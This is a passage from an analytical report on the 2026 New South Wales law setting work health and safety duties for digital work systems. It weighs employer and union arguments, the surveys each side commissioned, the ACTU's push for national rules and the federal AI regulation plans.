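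Antonovsky is right about the injury, but the source of the target affects how easily anyone can discover the problem. A driver can ask a manager where the target came from, and a union official can interview that manager, but if a program set the target, the manager may not know. The institute's argument is therefore a stronger objection to a special duty than to a special rule on inspection. That is a problem for the employers, who objected far more to the inspections.

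The duplication argument also weakens some of what the employers said about cost. If the general duty already requires a business to manage the risks of its software, spelling that out can't impose a heavy new load on a business that has been complying. In their joint statement, employers mostly avoided this contradiction by calling the duties redundant and the access rights harmful. Business NSW did not avoid it, because it spoke of "a heavy new regulatory load" on hundreds of thousands of businesses. Some of the load is new, because section 21A requires a business to consider four named risks even where it has no reason to suspect any of them, but this is a modest addition to what a careful employer would do anyway.

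### Cost, investment and the other states

The joint statement predicted that the bill would undermine housing supply and investment decisions, because construction, energy and resources projects depend on complex digital systems. The Business Council expected a "chilling effect on innovation", with companies becoming hesitant about tools that help them plan workloads. Neither estimated the size of the damage. The government also introduced the bill without a regulatory impact statement or cost analysis, according to Dynamic Business. It later promised a funding package to help businesses and unions understand their obligations.

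To comply, a business will need to know which of its programs allocate work, who can operate them, and how to show an official one part without exposing the rest. Working this out could take days for a small firm with a single integrated system and no lawyer. The law seems unlikely to stop a housing development, though. The largest fine for a company that refuses to help is less than $80,000, so a developer would worry more about delay or a leak of commercial information. The first real evidence of the law's effects will come only after the inspection power starts.

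Employers also objected that New South Wales had acted alone. In an earlier joint statement, quoted in HRD's *Businesses sound alarm over NSW's digital guardrails proposal*, business groups argued that monitoring emerging hazards was the job of Safe Work Australia, where governments, employers and unions are all represented. The Australian Industry Group complained in *Passage of fundamentally flawed and unwarranted Digital Work Systems Bill in NSW* that the state had diverged from every other jurisdiction while Safe Work Australia was working on harmonisation. Business NSW wanted the state to depart from the model laws only on issues specific to New South Wales, and scheduling software is not such an issue.

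The law does differ from the model laws, and the government did not deny it. The government said that it supported harmonisation but that workers needed protection now. If the employers are right that the model laws already cover these risks, a retailer with warehouses in Sydney and Brisbane can use much the same risk assessment in both. The practical difference is that a union official in Sydney will be able to require help with the software, which a national employer can prepare for without redesigning its systems.

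### What the surveys measure

The Business Council commissioned the firm CT Group to poll 1,021 people in New South Wales. Of those polled, 75% were concerned about data breaches and personal information "being accessed or exposed", and 44% thought the bill would harm jobs and investment. Only 16% were comfortable with union access to customer databases, and 23% with access to internal emails.

The sample is large enough, but the council's release after the bill passed gives only the results and not the questions. The wording matters because most people would say they were worried about data breaches if asked about almost any system. Respondents asked about union access to emails in general may also have imagined much wider access than the bill allowed if they did not know that an official must suspect a safety breach and can see only relevant systems. The 44% figure records what voters expected,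 so it is not evidence that investment will fall.

The council's most quoted result was that just 5% thought unions should investigate workplace technology. Black presented this as the share of people who "trust unions to police workplace technology". But respondents were saying who should do the job, and someone who trusts unions can still prefer a government inspector. Ragtrader's *NSW voters reject giving unions digital powers in workplaces* reports that 61% chose government. Read as a preference about who should investigate, the result supports Business NSW's proposal to leave inspections to SafeWork NSW, but it does not show that people wanted no inspections.

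The Redbridge poll for Unions NSW, which found strong support for tougher regulation, is compatible with all this. According to the union release on Medianet (2026), 49% of respondents said they had very little or no say over how their workplace introduced AI and digital systems, while 31% said they had some or a lot. Many people probably want stricter rules enforced by the government.

In September 2026, seven months after the vote, Unions NSW published a larger study, *AI fails to reduce workloads as unpaid overtime becomes further entrenched*, based on a national survey of more than 6,600 workers. In the survey, 63% reported no change in their unpaid overtime after AI arrived, and 13% reported more. One in five said their employer expected higher output as a direct result of AI. Thomas Costa, the incoming secretary of Unions NSW, concluded that employers were using AI to extract more from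 their workers.

The figures support a weaker conclusion than the one Unions NSW drew. It added the 63% and the 13% to say that AI had "failed to reduce workloads" for more than three-quarters of workers, but unpaid overtime is only one part of workload, and a person's work may become easier or harder even if their hours stay the same. The release does not account for the other 24%. If most of them reported less unpaid overtime because of AI, they would outnumber those who reported more.

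The sample also looks unusual, because 88% of respondents worked unpaid overtime every week, with an average of 7.8 hours across the survey. This suggests that people with a grievance about overtime were more likely to answer. Unions NSW does not explain in the release how it recruited them. The share working unpaid overtime had risen by only two percentage points since its 2024 survey, so most of the problem predates the recent spread of AI. The finding about higher output is more useful, because rising expectations are close to the "excessive or unreasonable workloads" in section 21A. But the workers described what employers expected of them after adopting AI, which does not show that a program had allocated unsafe work.

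Evidence from outside the two sides is more relevant to the duties than either survey. Dynamic Business notes that France fined Amazon €32 million in late 2023 for excessive surveillance of its workers, including through a system that generated alerts about their speed and breaks. The ruling was under data protection law, so it establishes that the monitoring was intrusive but not that it injured workers. In Australia, a federal parliamentary committee cautioned against excessive monitoring in *Data, privacy and surveillance*, a chapter of its report on AI and automated decisions at work. The committee drew on evidence from the federal employment department that adopting AI can lead employers to collect still more data about their staff.

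The evidence most closely tied to physical harm comes from the 2024 federal inquiry that Warren quoted in the NSW Parliament debate. A Canberra food delivery driver told the inquiry that when traffic delayed drivers, the app sent warnings and threatened to deactivate them if they did not speed up. This is one worker's account, but it matches the study of speeding and fatigued drivers that Warren also quoted. Both support a duty to check how an app allocates work, but neither helps decide whether a union official or a government inspector should do it.

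## Can the law serve the ACTU as a model for the whole country?

The New South Wales law is a better model for the duties the ACTU wants than for union inspections. The ACTU has asked for national rules on AI and surveillance at work, and some of them could use the wording of the state's duties. The inspection power comes with a notice rule of a kind the ACTU opposes. The power had also not taken effect by June 2026, so other governments could not yet study how it worked in practice.

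### How a state rule becomes a national one

Usually, Safe Work Australia proposes a change to the model laws, the ministers responsible for WHS decide whether to accept it, and each parliament then chooses whether to enact it. The ACTU takes part directly in proposing changes because it fills two member positions at Safe Work Australia, but it has no vote among the ministers.

Getting enough ministers to agree would be hard. When they responded to the last full review of the model laws, which Marie Boland completed in 2018, each decision needed the support of at least two-thirds of them, according to DEWR, the federal employment department. The Commonwealth, the six states and the two mainland territories each have a minister, so under that rule New South Wales would need the support of five others. Victoria's minister also has a say, even though Victoria has not adopted the model laws.

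The process is also slow. According to Safe Work Australia, ministers considered the response to Boland's review only in May 2021. In November 2025 the ACTU was still asking for the steps of risk management to be written into the model Act, as Boland had recommended.

A state can copy another state's law without waiting for the model Act to change. New South Wales and Queensland have both already departed from the model Act with a section 26A that makes codes of practice compulsory. A sympathetic government could adopt the digital duties in the same way, and if a few states did so, Safe Work Australia would have a stronger reason to change the model.

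### Harmonising upwards

WHS ministers began the current attempt to revise the model laws in September 2024 by asking for a review to ensure that the laws "provide the highest level of protection for workers", according to Safe Work Australia's *Best practice review*. They also asked the reviewers to assess where states had departed from the model. Safe Work Australia published a discussion paper on 1 September 2025 and received 118 responses, according to its consultation summary, *Best Practice Review of the model Work Health and Safety laws* (2026).

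The ACTU, whose 35 affiliates have nearly two million members, responded on 3 November. Its strategy, set out in *Submission by the Australian Council of Trade Unions* (2025), is to harmonise upwards. When states differ, the ACTU wants the model laws to adopt the rule that protects workers best. It argues that a state should depart from the model only to give workers more protection or stronger rights, and that no state should have to weaken its law for consistency.

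The ACTU wants Safe Work Australia to review state variations from the model laws every year and judge which are best practice. Once Safe Work Australia's members had endorsed the findings, the findings would go to the ministers. Safe Work Australia would also publish an annual scorecard of the states that had not adopted the model laws. Under this system, New South Wales could legislate first on algorithms, and other states would face pressure to follow.

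The plan's weakness is that it could leave the laws permanently inconsistent. A state may go further than the model at any time, while the model changes only when enough ministers agree. If ministers take as long as they did over Boland's review, the leading states will have changed their laws again before the others catch up. The ACTU says it wants national consistency, but under its rule stronger protection comes first whenever the two conflict.

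### Why the ACTU wants more than a code

In Australian safety law, an Act sets general duties, regulations add detailed requirements, and codes of practice explain how to comply. Under the model Act, a business does not have to follow a code, but a court can use the code as evidence of what the business should have known about a risk.

A federal inquiry into the digital transformation of workplaces recommended a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The ACTU replied that explicit provisions in the Act or regulations would manage the risks more effectively. The New South Wales law matches the ACTU's strategy most closely on this point, because it puts the digital duties in the Act itself.

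The ACTU also wants every jurisdiction to make compliance with codes compulsory unless a business meets a higher standard. This would reduce the difference between a code and a regulation. The ACTU admits that compulsory codes would need wording as precise as a regulation's, so they could lose the flexibility that makes them useful, and that governments might feel less need to write regulations.

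The ACTU points to the regulation on hazardous manual handling as a model for the content of new rules. That regulation lists matters for a business to consider when deciding how to prevent injuries, such as the layout of the workplace and the weight of what workers move. The ACTU complains that psychological hazards mostly lack such lists. The four risks in section 21A of the New South Wales Act amount to such a list for software that allocates work, and a drafter of national rules could borrow it with little change.

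The ACTU also asks for the "hierarchy of control", which ranks safety measures from most to least effective, to apply to psychological hazards as well as physical ones. If software set a dangerous pace, an employer would have to consider slowing it before offering staff a course on coping with stress. The digital provisions add no such ranking and rely on the general duty to eliminate or minimise risks, which the ACTU thinks gives employers too much discretion.

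AI is also a smaller part of the submission than the ACTU's later campaigning might suggest. Workplace surveillance, AI and automated decisions together are one of the 13 areas it lists for possible new regulations, along with slips and falls, traffic management and indoor air quality. The ACTU separately asks for the national list of psychosocial hazards to include intrusive surveillance, as the Commonwealth's code already does.

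### What the ACTU took from New South Wales

The submission describes recent New South Wales reforms on union prosecutions, not the digital work systems law, as "a clear model for national best practice". Those reforms let a union prosecute a safety offence once the regulator has declined to.

The digital provisions are not in the pages on union entry or in Appendix 1, the ACTU's list of state rules worth copying. The appendix does include other New South Wales rules on entry, such as the wider rights to gather evidence that permit holders gained in 2025. Elsewhere the ACTU supports the state's existing requirements for delivery riders and online platforms, which are separate from the 2026 Act.

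Timing partly explains the omission, because the separate digital bill was still more than two weeks away. But the ACTU could have cited the New South Wales proposal, since it based one recommendation on a proposed South Australian amendment that would let officials take samples away for testing. Unions NSW could also have raised the proposal through the reference group that the ACTU drew on, which had members from every state labour council. The ACTU lists submissions it endorses, including those of the Queensland, South Australian and Western Australian labour councils, but none from Unions NSW.

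The law's value to the ACTU as a model is therefore an inference from the ACTU's strategy. The inference is fairly strong for the duties, which do what the ACTU asked for and are where it asked for them to be. The ACTU's requests on inspections also support it, but they are less specific. The ACTU wants permit holders everywhere to be able to record video, stay as long as the purpose of the entry requires, and request documents after an inspection. It also wants unions that prosecute to have information-gathering powers comparable to the regulator's, which would go well beyond asking an employer for help with a rostering program.

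Union prosecutions would make digital inspections more powerful, because an official who found a program setting unsafe workloads would have evidence for a case the union could bring itself if the regulator declined. The ACTU regards union prosecutions as a remedy when regulators lack the resources to prosecute. Employers who already distrust union access would probably see a further danger, because a union that can receive part of a fine has a financial interest in finding a breach.

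### Twenty-four hours and forty-eight

In 2025 Queensland brought back a rule that officials must give 24 hours' notice before entering a workplace over a suspected breach. The model Act requires notice only as soon as practicable after entry. Queensland's rule has an exception for serious and immediate risks, but the ACTU still called it an unnecessary barrier that could delay the resolution of urgent safety concerns.

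New South Wales requires twice as much notice for a digital inspection, and SafeWork NSW lists no exception for urgent cases. The ACTU can't easily condemn the first rule and present the second as best practice.

Queensland, however, took away officials' ability to enter first and give notice afterwards. The 48-hour notice requirement in New South Wales applies to a new power to demand help, so unions there still gain overall. A software inspection can also wait more easily than an inspection of a scaffold that might collapse, unless the software is directing people into danger that day.

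However, an employer can change a program's settings in minutes. An official who arrives two days later may see a reasonable pick rate that was not in place when the workers complained. Old logs would show the change if the employer had kept them and the official knew to ask for them.

By the ACTU's test, the national version should keep the power to require help but drop the 48-hour notice rule, because only the power strengthens protection. Ministers may be unwilling to separate the two. The upper house added the notice rule while employers were attacking the bill over access, and other governments would face the same pressure. South Australia has also tightened its conditions on union entry, to the ACTU's displeasure, so a wider entry power would run against recent policy in at least two states.

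### What the national review recommended

Safe Work Australia planned to give its final report to ministers in August 2026, and the report became public on 19 October. According to the ACTU's summary, the Review recommends a national strategy on AI and emerging technologies, covering risks from surveillance, work allocation, work intensity and workers' loss of control. It also recommends stronger rights to representation and consultation, and better enforcement.

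The proposed strategy covers subjects close to the four risks in section 21A, so the reviewers evidently accepted that these are safety problems. But a strategy is much weaker than a duty, because an employer cannot breach a strategy and an inspector cannot issue an improvement notice under one. The strategy could lead to regulations later, which would have to go through the ministers and the parliaments.

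Straight after describing the Review's recommendations on enforcement, the ACTU says in its summary that unions should have the right to step in when regulators do not prosecute. This is the ACTU's own demand, which it does not attribute to the Review. The ACTU also lists no recommendation on union entry or access to digital systems. The Review probably did not make one, because the ACTU would have had every reason to announce it.

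In July 2026 Safe Work Australia released national guidance on the safety risks of AI at work, warning that introducing or changing digital technology may create new risks or alter existing ones, according to FoodProcessing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace*. The guidance creates no new duty, but it may have some legal effect because employers will find it harder to argue that these risks were unforeseeable.

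### The employers' case for uniformity

Employers want the model laws to stay general and the states to follow them closely, and they made the same argument against the digital bill. In the national consultation, businesses asked for industry-based laws that were easy to understand. Safe Work Australia also heard growing concern about differences between jurisdictions.

The ACTU makes a similar complaint about differences between state laws when they inconvenience unions. Officials who work across state borders may need a separate permit for each state, which the ACTU calls inefficient and a threat to harmonised laws. It wants states to recognise each other's permits. A company could object on the same grounds to having to prepare for digital inspections in one state but not in another.

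Uniformity does not favour either side's version of the law, however, because the laws would be just as uniform if every state adopted the New South Wales duties as if New South Wales repealed them. To defend the more general wording, employers therefore have to rely on their argument that the new duties are redundant, which does little to answer the case for the inspection power.

The strongest argument from uniformity is that New South Wales legislated too early. Safe Work Australia was already reviewing the model laws, and if the state had waited a year, it could have drafted its provisions to fit the result. By the ACTU's account, however, the Review recommended a strategy and did not provide any legislative text for the state to match.

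### Two reviews of the state law

The New South Wales law leaves room to move back towards the national model. Under what is now section 276D, the minister must review the digital provisions if the model laws come to cover the same matters. Mallesons connects this requirement to the national review.

A review alone would not repeal the duties or the inspection power. Parliament would have to pass another law to remove them. Neither a national AI strategy nor guidance would trigger the section, because neither is a model law.

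If ministers added the digital duties to the model laws but left out union inspections, section 276D would require the New South Wales minister to reconsider the state's provisions, and employers would have a strong argument for matching the national version. The ACTU could then win the duties across the country but lose the inspection power in the one state that had passed it. The ACTU would answer that a state may always keep the stronger rule, but section 276D does not require the minister to follow that principle.

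The other review requires the minister to examine the Act once the review provision has been in force for 12 months, and to table a report in Parliament within 18 months of the provision's start, according to SafeWork NSW. Those periods did not start with the Act's assent in February 2026. If the provision started in March 2027, for example, the review would be due in March 2028 and the report by September 2028.

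The minister's report could help the ACTU's case more than any argument about principle if it showed that union officials had used the inspection power to find real hazards without misusing data. It would be less useful if the review period began well before the inspection power took effect, because unions might hardly have used the power by the time the minister reported.

### Employers and developers

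The ACTU was also pursuing a federal law by November 2026. When its secretary, Melissa Donnelly, appeared before the federal parliamentary committee on AI, the ACTU wanted a regulatory framework in place before large American developers could train models in Australia. Sugue reports that it also sought public investment in Australian AI. Donnelly complained that National Australia Bank had announced 2,500 job cuts and would not confirm to the union whether AI was involved.

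Safety law would help little with that complaint. The New South Wales duties concern harm to health from digital systems, so they do not require a bank to explain redundancies or to get consent before it uses employees' work to train a model. Job insecurity can be a psychosocial hazard, and the ACTU wants the national code to list it as one, but managing the stress of possible job cuts does not prevent the cuts. Copying the state law nationally would therefore leave much of the ACTU's AI agenda unaddressed.

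On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that planned AI Standards legislation would include mandatory protections and a dedicated regulator. Unions had sought legislated protections since 2024, according to the ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*. Two weeks after the announcement, the parliamentary committee delivered its final report, with more than 40 recommendations. Its proposals ranged from copyright payments to a new safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

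The ACTU's welcome suggests that the legislation is aimed mainly at the companies that build AI. The ACTU wants the regulator to impose significant penalties on large AI developers, and it treats protections as a condition of training frontier models in Australia. It also says that workers' rights must deal with the harm employers cause by using AI to cut jobs and intensify work. Donnelly had asked the committee for a regulator to oversee AI in workplaces. A regulator for AI developers would meet only part of that request unless the legislation also covered employers.

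| Measure | Who would have to comply | Position |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales digital duties | Businesses in the state that use digital work systems | Passed, but not in force in June 2026 |
| A digital duty in the model WHS laws | Businesses using AI, in each jurisdiction that enacts it | The ACTU's aim; the Review proposed a strategy, on the ACTU's account |
| Safe Work Australia's AI guidance | Nobody, though it may inform existing duties | Released by July 2026 |
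| Federal AI Standards legislation | Probably AI developers, and possibly employers | Announced in November 2026 |

A federal law would have a large advantage for the ACTU, because a single parliament could pass it without waiting for two-thirds of the WHS ministers to agree and then for each state to act. But a rule for developers cannot easily replace a duty on employers. If a developer sells a scheduling program that is safe at its default settings and a warehouse manager then sets a pace that injures people, the manager's employer is the one that can slow the pace.
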